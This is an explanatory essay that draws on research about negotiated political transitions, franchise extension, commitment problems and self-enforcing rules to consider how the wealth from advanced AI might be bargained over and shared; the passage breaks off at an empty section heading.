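# What negotiated political transitions teach about sharing the wealth from advanced AI

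## What is a pacted transition, and what would be bargained over in an AI economy?

A pacted transition is a change of political regime that the rulers negotiate with their opponents. The rulers give up some or all of their hold on the state in return for promises, for example that no court will try the generals or that the new government will leave private property in its owners' hands. Spain made such a transition after the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter recounts in *Reflections on ‘Transitology’* that Spain's success encouraged imitation as far away as Uruguay, Poland, Hungary and South Africa.

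Advanced AI could give people a reason to strike similar bargains. If machines come to do most of the work, much of a country's income may go to whoever owns the machines, and everyone else will want a share. The owners might refuse, or agree under certain conditions, or a government might be strong enough to tax them without their agreement. Political scientists have studied for four decades how people with a great deal to lose agree to give some of it up, and what happens to those promises later. Few of them had AI in mind, so most of the comparison has to be inferred.

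### What makes an agreement a pact

The standard definition comes from Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter's *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), which drew together a research project on Southern Europe and Latin America. It defines a pact as an explicit agreement among "a select set of actors" that redefines the rules for exercising power and guarantees the "vital interests" of everyone who enters it. The parties may keep the terms secret. A pact may run for a fixed period or last as long as everyone still consents.

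The core of a pact is mutual restraint. Each side could hurt the other but agrees not to. The parties usually agree not to use violence or appeal to outsiders (the army or the masses), and they often commit to settling their next dispute with another pact. This only makes sense when neither side can do without the other and neither can impose the outcome it wants. The hardest question for the comparison is probably whether the owners of advanced AI will be in this position with any other group.

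O'Donnell and Schmitter acknowledged that pacts bring democracy closer "by undemocratic means", because a few leaders, often from oligarchic groups, remove certain matters from voters' control before voters have had a say.

A pact is one of four routes out of authoritarian rule. Schmitter credits this fourfold scheme to his later work with the political scientist Terry Karl, though writers often attribute it to the 1986 book. Karl's *Getting to Democracy* (1991) sorted the routes by who drives the change and by whether it comes through compromise or force.

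| | Mostly compromise | Mostly force |
|---|---|---|
| **Elites drive it** | Pact | Imposition |
| **Masses drive it** | Reform | Revolution |

Countries can move from one type of transition to another. In Karl's reading, Poland began with reform when the trade union Solidarity rose, moved towards a pact in 1981, and then shifted to imposition when the military regime rejected the emerging rules. It returned to a pact in 1989, when the regime and Solidarity agreed on restricted elections, and those elections led to reform again.

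Imposition is the type of transition to keep in mind for AI. In an imposition, incumbents with enough cohesion and resources can dictate the new rules, and their opponents must accept the terms or risk exclusion. By that definition, a profit-sharing scheme that AI owners design alone and then announce is an imposition, however generous it is.

### Who sits at the table, and what they trade

A regime that looks solid from outside usually contains two camps, hard-liners and soft-liners. Hard-liners want authoritarian rule to continue. Some mainly want to keep their offices and their share of the spoils, and O'Donnell and Schmitter remark that dealing with them would largely be a matter of finding the right price. The core hard-liners, however, believe they have a mission to rid politics of democracy's "disorders", and money does not sway them. Soft-liners may have been just as ready to use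 repression at the start, but they come to realise that the regime will eventually need some kind of electoral legitimacy and cannot wait too long before restoring some freedoms.

The opposition also divides into groups. *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation* (Mainwaring, 1989) sets out a scheme, first published by O'Donnell in 1979, that separates moderates, who will negotiate with the regime, from radicals, whom O'Donnell called maximalists and who refuse to negotiate at all. A third group, the opportunists, are former regime supporters who join the opposition late and hope to gain by it. A pact is in essence a deal between soft-liners in the regime and moderates in the opposition, and each has to keep the extremists on its own side from wrecking it.

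O'Donnell and Schmitter claimed that every transition starts, directly or indirectly, with a split inside the regime. Mainwaring accepts that a split is necessary but thinks this emphasis is one-sided, because pressure from outside the regime can produce the soft-liners. If the same is true of AI, the public could help create sympathetic owners instead of waiting for them to appear.

Pacts deal with three main subjects:

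- **The military.** Officers leave government and their opponents agree not to pursue them for past abuses. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought Brazil had a pact of this type, clear in its effect though never explicit.
- **Political competition.** Parties share out offices and narrow what they will fight about. In Colombia at the end of the 1950s, Karl notes, leaders settled who would hold the presidency before anyone voted.
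- **The economy.** The state, employers and unions agree on how to behave while the rules are in flux. Spain's Moncloa pact of 1977 is the best-known example.

Karl adds religious and ethnic pacts, which matter less here. The economic pact matters most, and O'Donnell and Schmitter judged it the hardest to reach and to enforce. Union leaders and business associations often cannot make their own members comply. The two sides also want assurances on different schedules: owners want to know that their property is safe for the foreseeable future, and workers that their claims will "eventually be met".

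Pacts typically transferred political office but left private fortunes alone, which makes them an awkward model for anyone who hopes to use them to share wealth. Protecting wealth also helped the settlements last. Looking back after more than twenty-five years, Schmitter concluded that recent democracies were far less threatening to propertied groups than he would have expected, and that this had removed a major incentive to restore the old regime.

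### The economic problem

National income goes partly to people who work and partly to people who own things. Economists call the owners' part the capital share. Suppose a country earns 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to owners. AI then doubles output to 200 while total wages stay at 60. The capital share has gone from 40% to 70% and the owners have received the entire gain, although workers as a group earn exactly what they did before. If total wages also drop to 30, the country is twice as rich and most people who live by working are poorer. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is what the worry amounts to.)

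Whether wages would fall depends on how much work remains that only people can do. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any task a person can. In the model, slow automation always leaves enough work for humans, and wages may rise forever. Full automation makes wages collapse. They can also collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment in new productive assets, because there is then too little capital to employ all the workers. The economist Daniel Susskind doubts that societies would let automation go that far. People may prefer human teachers, artists and psychologists, or feel obliged to keep a human involved in medicine and politics.

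In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the outcome also depends on whether production needs human thinking. As long as it does, the scarcity of human thinking limits growth, and the rise in inequality eventually fades. Once human thinking is no longer essential, growth speeds up and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Inequality may then overshoot at first if ownership of AI is more unequal than ownership of other capital. The paper also considers a future in which the gains go to the AI itself and not to any human. Bargaining with owners would not help in that case, so the comparison with pacts covers only futures in which people still own and control the machines.

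If jobs disappear, governments will lose tax revenue just as more people need support. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment provided just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain.

### What economists expect

The wave of layoffs that many people feared in early 2026 did not come. In mid-November, the four-week average of new American claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hiring, however, was weak. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

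Goldman Sachs thinks the job losses from AI are still to come. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%, assuming AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, explains the reasoning about timing: the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good years, fell in successive recessions, and did not recover. If AI follows that pattern, demands for a settlement would come suddenly, during a slump, when public money is short.

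Others expect much less trouble. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, but he expects years and probably decades of often unpleasant upheaval within and between jobs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". At the other extreme, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei has since also observed that when machines take over 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%.

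The most systematic evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but most still expected the economy to stay near its historical trends. If AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists' median forecast for 2050 was that growth would be 3.5% a year and the share of adults in the labour force would have fallen from about 62% to 55%. About half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. The participation forecasts varied widely, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 45.5% and 61%, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

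*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes informed people's disagreement about AI's economic effects mainly to assumptions about the technology, since AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. That may well explain why published estimates range from marginal effects to explosive growth. It does not explain the disagreement in the survey by Karger and colleagues, who had all respondents forecast under the same descriptions of AI progress. Respondents disagreed about the long run mostly because they held different views of what highly capable AI would do to an economy.

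The projected concentration of wealth matters more to a bargain over wealth than the headline job losses. In the economists' rapid scenario, unemployment reaches only 6%, but the richest tenth of households increase their share of wealth from 71% to 80% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Wealth can become considerably more concentrated without mass joblessness, so the question of sharing it would arise even if the calmer employment forecasts turn out right.

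### The parties to an AI bargain

AI owners are the founders, investors and shareholders of the companies that build and run the systems. They may disagree with one another. Amodei has suggested a special tax on AI companies while admitting, in a remark Dorrell quotes, that it was "definitely not in my economic interest to say that". Soft-liners talk this way, but such statements commit them to little until someone drafts the tax.

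Governments were the incumbents in the historical cases, but in an AI economy they fall somewhere between the two sides. They can tax and regulate AI companies, but they may also come to depend on them for revenue. Dorrell sees a risk that governments would then answer to a narrower set of corporate interests.

Workers can use strikes to bargain for as long as employers need their labour. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023 after striking for nearly five months. American dockworkers later demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries but settled for protection against fully automated equipment, the kind of compromise moderates would accept.

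Many voters are also workers, but the vote is a separate source of leverage, and it is available to pensioners and others who have no labour to withhold. According to a count cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026), voters went against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. Electricity and water use drove much of that opposition, so the results are weak evidence that voters want AI wealth to be shared, but better evidence that they can obstruct something AI companies need.

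People in countries without AI companies have neither instrument. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue, in work cited by Karger and colleagues, that AI concentrates profits in the most developed economies and makes it harder for poorer countries to grow as they did in the twentieth century. Pacts are partly meant to exclude outsiders, so a deal between AI companies and their home electorates could meet every part of O'Donnell and Schmitter's definition and still leave out most of humanity.

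It is debatable who the incumbents are. Most proposals for sharing AI wealth assume they are the AI owners, whose wealth a bargain would redistribute. But much of that wealth doesn't exist yet, whereas workers already earn wages, which the tax system relies on. To dockworkers, the AI companies look like the challengers, and workers look like an established group that wants guarantees before it allows a new order. Who is treated as the incumbent determines whether the first guarantees protect property or livelihoods.

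We cannot use past pacts to estimate how likely AI owners are to share. When Schmitter began his project with O'Donnell, he estimated that two of every three attempts at democracy in Latin America since 1900 had ended in a return to autocracy. Anyone who applied that rate to the countries in the project would have been badly wrong, because more than twenty-five years later he could not name one that had suffered a sudden relapse. He warns that scholars who extrapolate from earlier transitions, or draw "lessons" from them, are likely to make serious errors, and an AI economy differs from those cases much more than they differed from one another. Past pacts can still show how particular devices worked, such as what officers did once they had their amnesty, and they provide some warnings. Karl's warning, the most uncomfortable one here, is that guarantees generous enough to keep every powerful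 group's support may later stop a society from becoming more equal.

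## Why would people who hold power or wealth agree to share it?

Rulers who can safely keep everything have little reason to negotiate. In the best-known explanation of why elites share power, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that they do so when they fear a revolution and cannot prevent it by promising money. Other scholars think elites concede because they lose little by doing so, because they want protection from the state, or because they expect to do well afterwards. Each account implies different conditions under which AI owners might share.

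### Revolt, promises and the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why the rich in several Western countries gave the vote to poorer people during the nineteenth century, when those people were likely to use it to tax them. Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the reform of 1832, said openly, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

The example below follows the newer version of the model, from *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu 2026), with invented round numbers. A country's income is 100 a year. A small elite takes 60, and everyone else (the poor, in the model) shares 40. The elite runs the government and sets the taxes. The poor have no vote, but they can revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the poor owning everything, but it permanently destroys part of the economy. If it destroys 40,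 the poor will share 60 a year instead of 40, so they gain by revolting. In general, the poor gain when the elite's share of income is larger than the share that revolt would destroy. If the elite took only 35, the poor would already have 65, and a revolt would reduce that to 60.

The elite loses everything in a revolution, so it would rather pay the poor to prevent one. But the poor can revolt only when they are able to organise and act together, and those moments soon pass. Suppose such a moment comes one year in ten. The elite will hand over money in that year, but has no reason to in the other nine. Even if it gave up its entire income in every threatened year, the poor would receive 100 in one year out of ten and 40 in the rest, an average of 46. If the poor are patient, they will revolt, because they could have 60 afterwards.

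The vote solves the problem because people still have it after the crowds go home. A poor majority that sets taxes every year needs to take only 20 a year from the rich to be as well off as after a revolution. The rich then keep 40 a year, which is worse for them than paying out in occasional bad years, so they extend the vote only when such payments would not be enough to prevent a revolt.

Extending the vote is less necessary when the threat of revolt is more frequent. If the poor could revolt one year in three, the same payments would bring them an average of 60, and the promise would be just enough to prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it. By the same logic, a permanently well-organised public might extract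 regular payments from AI owners without gaining any control, while a public that can frighten them only once in a generation needs something it can keep, such as voting rights or shares.

The example depends on two assumptions. One is that the poor judge the elite only by its present circumstances, not by its record. Acemoglu also works out a version in which the poor punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity, which lets the elite credibly promise more. With the numbers above, a very patient elite would keep paying even in quiet years, because it would eventually lose everything if it cheated. The elite's credibility therefore depends largely on whether people will remember the promise and still be able to punish a breach years later.

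The other is that the elite does not use force. When Acemoglu adds repression to the model, it always works, and it costs the elite a share of its income only in the year it is used. Under those assumptions, a patient elite in the example would never concede the vote. Even if repression wiped out the elite's whole income one year in ten, the elite would lose an average of 6 a year, compared with 20 under democracy. Conceding makes sense only if repression does lasting damage, if the elite cares mostly about the present, or if the soldiers might refuse to shoot (a possibility the model leaves out).

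Inequality makes repression more tempting to the rich, because a poorer majority would vote for higher taxes. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges when inequality is moderate. If AI concentrates wealth further, the public will have more to gain from forcing a settlement, but owners will also give up more if they accept one.

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) considers how recessions and coups affect power-sharing. People have less income to lose from a revolt or a coup during a recession, and very unequal countries may swing between democracy and dictatorship. Argentina's democracy fell to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Spreading assets through land reform or education can stabilize a democracy, because voters who own more demand less redistribution later. But elites who see such a reform coming may stage a coup to stop it, as in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile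 in 1973. Similarly, a long debate over giving citizens a stake in AI companies could give opponents time to block it.

Extending the vote does not always reduce inequality. In England and Wales the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person has everything, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, after two extensions of the vote. But Acemoglu reports that in later research across many countries, democracies raise more tax yet seem to reduce inequality only slightly, if at all. A possible reason comes from another model he developed with Robinson, in which a small elite responds to democracy by spending enough on lobbying and similar means to cancel out the voters' gain. The elite is more likely to succeed when it has few members and a lot at stake, and both are true of the leading AI companies.

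### Conceding without being cornered

The political scientist Carles Boix agrees that the rich fear the taxes a poor majority would vote for. His *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) describes conditions that would make those taxes bearable. One is that incomes are already similar, so the majority has little to gain from high taxes. Another is that wealth is mobile, since financiers can keep taxes down by threatening to move their money abroad. Landowners can't move their land, so they have strong reason to fight democracy.

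Boix argues that owners of mobile wealth readily agree to share power because they give up little by doing so, since they can move their wealth abroad if taxes rise too far. AI wealth is partly mobile. A finished data centre is about as hard to move as a farm, but software, patents and profits cross borders easily. Owners of these mobile assets might not much mind the public having a say over their taxes, but the public might not gain much from it, because the owners could move the assets elsewhere.

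In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that explanations of democratization focus too much on the poor, and that pressure for democracy usually comes from people who are getting rich but have no control over the state. Nineteenth-century manufacturers worried less about the poor than about a government of landowners that could take their property, so they wanted wider suffrage as protection. Growing income inequality can therefore help democracy if it reflects a new group getting richer.

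AI owners look more like those manufacturers than like the old landlords. They may well support courts and legislatures that can restrain a government tempted to seize their systems. But they would want the bargain to protect their property, and they could get that protection by sharing power with other property owners. Under this argument, they would not need to share income with anyone else.

*The Strength to Concede* (2013), by Dan Slater and Joseph Wong, examines ruling parties in Asia that gave up dictatorship while they were still strong. It argues that these parties conceded because they expected to win elections and keep the country stable. Taiwan's Kuomintang, for example, ended martial law in 1987, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and did not lose the presidency until 2000. The best time to concede is when rulers have noticed the first signs of decline but still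 have plenty of support, because a party that waits until it is weak may not survive the change.

By this reasoning, AI owners would be most willing to share while they are confident of staying rich and influential afterwards. This is probably the most hopeful explanation for anyone who wants an early deal. But incumbents who concede while they are strong also set most of the terms, so the result may be closer to what Karl called imposition than to a pact.

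### Did fear move British voters in 1831?

Researchers cannot observe fear of revolution directly, so they look for its effects. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses the Swing riots to do this. The riots were an uprising of English farm labourers that lasted from August 1830 until the following spring. Poor harvests and mechanisation had worsened the labourers' already hard lives, and the rioters burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed threshing machines. The riots peaked between two general elections, the second of which, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform.

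Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot within that distance was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the share of seats won by pro-reform politicians, after allowing for earlier voting, patronage and the local economy. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which suggests that they had not just broken out in places that already favoured reform. Because the unrest had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate differences in exposure unrelated to local politics, and this method gave larger effects.

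Reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. In their main estimate, Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, although their figures (5.2 of the 13.7 percentage points) imply closer to two-fifths. The effect was large either way, which is good evidence that people with power become more willing to reform when they have seen disorder for themselves.

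It is weaker evidence for the rest of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because the rioters were farm labourers, who still could not vote after the Reform Act. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding people with some property. Acemoglu and Robinson note that, in their model, extending the vote without making the poor a majority has no value as a commitment. Frightened voters may have hoped that a limited reform would separate the radical leaders from the poor. AI owners alarmed by the anger of laid-off workers could likewise settle with a better-connected group instead.

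Members of Parliament responded to different pressures. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later paper by Aidt and Franck, examines the vote of 22 March 1831, when the bill passed by 302 to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced MPs more than violent unrest in the cities did, and the rural riots had no detectable effect. MPs also acted out of self-interest, and were more likely to support the bill if they represented places in counties that stood to gain seats. The two papers may not conflict, because most MPs did not live in the constituencies they represented and so were less likely than their voters to have had riots near their homes.

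Evidence from elsewhere also supports a role for fear. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats prompted reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. In the African study, riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points, according to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015).

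Fear of the poor is a common reason for rulers to give up power, but not a necessary one. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found that conflict over distribution between elites and the masses had helped bring about just over half of them. Many of the transitions took place in very unequal countries, which the theories of Boix and of Acemoglu and Robinson would not lead one to expect. In the cases without distributive conflict, rulers gave way for other reasons, such as foreign pressure or quarrels among themselves.

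### Has large levelling always required violence?

The historian Walter Scheidel is much more pessimistic. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he surveys inequality since the Stone Age and argues that only violent shocks have greatly reduced it: mass-mobilisation wars, revolutions that transform society, state collapse and deadly epidemics. By his account, elections, education and economic development have reduced it far less. If he is right, a negotiated settlement may change who governs but will not change the distribution of wealth much.

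Land reform in East Asia suggests that violence in one country can frighten elites in another into sharing. Acemoglu and Robinson cite figures showing that South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in its 1949 reform and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Neither place had a revolution, but both governments were reacting to the communist revolution in China, so Scheidel could reasonably count these cases as support for his argument.

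A better reply comes from ordinary taxes and benefits. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) compares three countries that had almost identical inequality before taxes and transfers in 2019.

| | Gini before taxes and transfers | Gini after |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 0.505 | 0.395 |
| **United Kingdom** | 0.508 | 0.366 |
| **Finland** | 0.512 | 0.273 |

Finland does this levelling every year without violence. Ova cautions that the starting figures are similar partly because of pensions and employment patterns. Scheidel would add that the world wars did much to create modern taxation and welfare states. That is a fair point, but a country that already has these systems does not need another war to use them. His evidence is also mostly about large reductions in existing inequality, but most AI wealth is still to come, and sharing new income as it arrives may meet less resistance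 than taking back old fortunes.

If bargains do need the threat of revolt, that threat may be getting weaker. In Ova's model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they gradually get used to being poorer, so the opportunity for revolt ends after roughly four to nine years. Personalised news feeds also make revolt harder to coordinate, because angry people cannot tell how many others are angry. These results are theoretical, with estimates of how fast people adapt taken from research on happiness, and nobody has directly measured how long the opportunity lasts. If the results are roughly right, people who want to use a crisis to win a share of AI wealth will have to get that share written into law within a few years.

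### What AI owners might gain by sharing

Some AI owners already argue from fear. Dario Amodei, for example, warned other billionaires that they will get a worse tax if they refuse a well-designed one. Elites have also had more positive reasons to share, and Acemoglu mentions two. Extending the vote can reduce the trading of favours for political support, which is expensive for the elite, and employers may have extended the vote because they needed educated workers. That need would largely disappear if machines did the work. Owners would still benefit from competent public administration, but this benefit would not oblige them to give anyone an income.

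They might, however, need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which a few owners hold all political power. People buy goods in order of need, one of each, until their money runs out. Each owner controls the efficient way of making one good. Before AI, that method requires skilled staff, whose salaries let them buy less essential goods. When AI replaces them, every owner saves on salaries, but the middle class disappears, and with it the buyers of anything beyond the basics.

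An invented example shows how this divides the owners. Each good sells for 1 and costs 0.50 to make. Each worker earns 10, which buys the ten most basic goods, so every worker buys the eighth good but can't afford the twelfth. Suppose the government taxes all profits at one-third and pays out the money as a universal basic income, which raises each worker's income to 12. Workers can now buy the twelfth good, so its owner favors the tax. The owner of the eighth good opposes it, because it takes a third of the profit without increasing sales.

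The outcome in Saint-Paul's model depends on how the owners settle their differences:

- **One owner decides.** An owner of a less essential good chooses a basic income just large enough for people to afford that good. If the state cannot collect enough tax to pay for it, the owner may prefer to restrict AI and keep the skilled staff in work.
- **Owners compete by paying politicians.** The policy that gives owners the largest total profit wins. In the example the tax reduces total profit per worker from 5 to 4, so the producers of necessities outbid the others and the basic income falls to zero.
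- **Owners expect redistribution anyway.** If producers of necessities think that public pressure will bring high taxes once AI arrives, they lobby to block AI, while producers of less essential goods become keener on it.

Owners as a group would lose money by funding a basic income, because they would pay out more than they earned back in extra sales. Some owners would gain from keeping their customers solvent, but each owner would prefer the others to pay. Even an owner who favours a basic income wants one large enough to sell their own product, and that amount may have little to do with what people need to live on. The popular argument that companies will have to support a basic income because somebody must buy their products is therefore too simple.

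Saint-Paul leaves out the possibility that owners might not need ordinary consumers. A company that sells AI services to governments, or to other highly automated companies, could stay profitable while most households became poorer. On this reasoning, soft-liners are more likely to come from companies that sell travel, entertainment and other things people give up when money is tight. The owners of computing power, electricity and other necessities would have much less to gain from a deal.

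## What makes a bargain hold after the balance of power shifts?

People who want a share of AI wealth may have more bargaining power today than they will ever have again. If machines take over the work, strikes will no longer hurt AI owners, who may then see no reason to keep a promise they made when strikes could hurt them. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. It can lead people to reject terms that would leave everyone better off and start a damaging conflict instead.

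### Fighting now to avoid a worse bargain later

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, given that war destroys things and there is always some division of the spoils that both sides would prefer. One of his answers concerns a state that is losing strength. Its rising rival does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it would promise generous terms for the future. But once the rival is strong, it can demand more, and the weaker state will have to give in. Both can foresee this, so the declining state may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not believe that its rival is dishonest or will ever invade.

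The same reasoning can apply to the public and the owners of AI. Suppose a country's income is 100 now and will be 1,000 later, once AI has spread. The two sides could have a confrontation, such as a general strike, a ban on new data centres or an attempt to nationalise the AI companies. The winner would take all income from then on, and the disruption would cost each side 150. The public would have a 60% chance of winning now, but only a 20% chance later. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that later income counts as much as income now.

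| | Public gets | Owners get |
|---|---|---|
| **Confrontation now** | 510 | 290 |
| **Waiting, on the best terms owners would honour** | 450 | 650 |
| **A binding 55% share for the public** | 605 | 495 |

A confrontation now gives the public 60% of 1,100, less 150, which is 510. If the public waits, the owners can give it the whole 100 now, but they cannot credibly promise much of the later 1,000. By then they could expect 650 from a confrontation (80% of 1,000, less 150), so they would break any promise that left them with less. The public would therefore get at most 350 later, or 450 in all. If the owners drove the hardest possible bargain, the public would get only 150 in all, because a late confrontation would be worth just 50 to it (20% of 1,000, less 150).

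The public is therefore better off fighting now, even though fighting destroys 300. A binding deal that gave the public a 55% share would leave both sides better off than fighting, the public by 95 and the owners by 205. But the owners would receive 450 of the later income if they kept the deal and could expect 650 if they broke it, so the public has no reason to believe they would keep it unless something prevents them from breaking it.

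In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when one side's fallback position improves by more than a peaceful deal would save. In the example, the owners' fallback rises from 290 to 650, a gain of 360, while peace saves only 300. If each side instead lost 200 in a confrontation, peace would save 400, and the owners could credibly offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. A fight is therefore easier to avoid when it would do more damage. Powell finds the same mechanism in several theories of domestic politics, including Acemoglu and Robinson's model of revolution and the vote.

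In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A government might similarly refuse AI companies a small concession, such as control of an essential public system, if granting it would weaken the government in every later negotiation.

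*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states. It estimates a more than 50% chance that, if only one country developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), that country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other country could hold it to its treaties. Rivals might go to war to prevent that, even though they would happily accept a guaranteed share of the benefits.

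Within a country, a public that is losing power may be more likely to act too late, after its leverage has gone, than to fight too early. Fearon's model treats each side as a single decision-maker who knows the odds, but a public consists of millions of people who disagree about whether they are losing power at all.

### Rules that losers have a reason to obey

States have no court above them, and some domestic bargains also have to survive without one. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), explains how that can work by imagining that a coin toss decides who governs. Suppose each term brings 100, of which the winner takes 70 and the loser 30, and the parties toss a fair coin at the start of every term. A loser who rebels has an even chance of taking everything for good, but the fighting permanently destroys a fifth of the income. Rebellion is therefore worth 40 a term.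 Accepting defeat brings only 30 this term but an average of 50 in later ones, so a reasonably patient loser accepts. The winner agrees to the next toss because refusing would provoke a rebellion. (Przeworski's argument is algebraic; these figures are only an illustration.)

Everyone obeys rules like these because they expect another chance, which makes the rules self-enforcing. If the coin favoured one party nine times out of ten, the other would average 34 a term and would do better to rebel. A settlement over AI wealth could work similarly if regular elections could change the tax rate and each side expected to win some of them.

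But each side must also be able to make the other regret breaking the rules. If AI owners were certain to win any fight, ignoring the rules would bring them 80 a term, against an average of 50 for obeying them. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast argue more generally that, for democracy to last, each group must be able to punish the other for abandoning the bargain. Przeworski's rules can therefore survive changes in who is winning, but probably not one side losing its power for good.

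He sees elections partly as a peaceful way of finding out who would win a fight. When all citizens are about equally strong, the side with more votes is also the stronger side. That stops being true once fighting becomes a technical profession, although votes still show what people would resist. If a government or a company could keep order with machines, it would learn even less from a lost election about its chances in a conflict.

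Przeworski also explains why the parties do not fix everyone's share in advance. No agreement can cover every situation, and whoever decides what it leaves open can use that power to weaken the other side. His solution is to settle what can be specified and let control over the rest change hands. An AI profit share would need something similar. Even if the law fixed the public's share at 20%, someone would have to decide what counts as profit, which subsidiaries to include and how to value services that a company provides to itself. If the owners always made those decisions, they could shrink the payment without breaking the agreement.

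The record of democracies gives this theory some support. According to figures Przeworski gave in the 1990s, democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and none had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055. The income finding is encouraging for the rich countries where most AI companies are based. But those countries became rich largely through their citizens' paid work, and the pattern may not hold if machines do that work.

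### Making a breach easy to recognise

A public can only punish a broken promise if enough people act together. Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), treats this as a coordination problem. Citizens disagree about what their rights are, so a ruler can violate one group's rights while keeping the support of another. Suppose AI owners owe two regions 50 each, and it takes both regions to stop them from breaking the deal. The owners could withhold the first region's 50, pay the second an extra 10 to stay quiet, and keep 40. The second region will refuse only if it expects to be cheated next and trusts the first to help when that happens.

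A pact can solve this problem by setting limits that everyone recognises. Econlib quotes an essay in which Weingast lists four conditions for a self-enforcing pact. It must set clear limits and procedures that people can rally around, and it must leave every party better off. The parties must all commit at the same time, and each must be willing to punish a violation, even one that would benefit it in the short run. His example is the American election of 1800. The Federalist government had passed laws that let it jail opposition newspaper editors, and enough Federalist voters thought this illegitimate that President John Adams lost.

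This suggests that the form of a payment matters as well as its size. If every citizen receives the same dividend on the same day under a published formula, everyone will notice a cut at once. A collection of grants, training schemes and regional funds could be worth as much, but owners or politicians could reduce it piece by piece. A model also quoted by Econlib supports this view. In it, enforcement by ordinary citizens requires rules that are general, published, clear, stable and applied only to future conduct.

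Getting the rules right may take more than one attempt. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* finds that the charter met the conditions for self-enforcement only in its reissued form. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises research finding that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years. A settlement meant to replace people's wages would have to last much longer.

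The economist Roger Myerson (2008) looks at the same problem from the ruler's side. Leaders need supporters, but supporters know that a leader with unchecked power may not reward them after winning. In his model, a leader therefore recruits more support by organising followers into a court that could remove the leader. Similarly, AI owners who wanted the public to believe they would share the wealth could give it real power to remove company directors, which would be much more credible than a promise to listen.

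### Giving up assets, paying penalties and moving slowly

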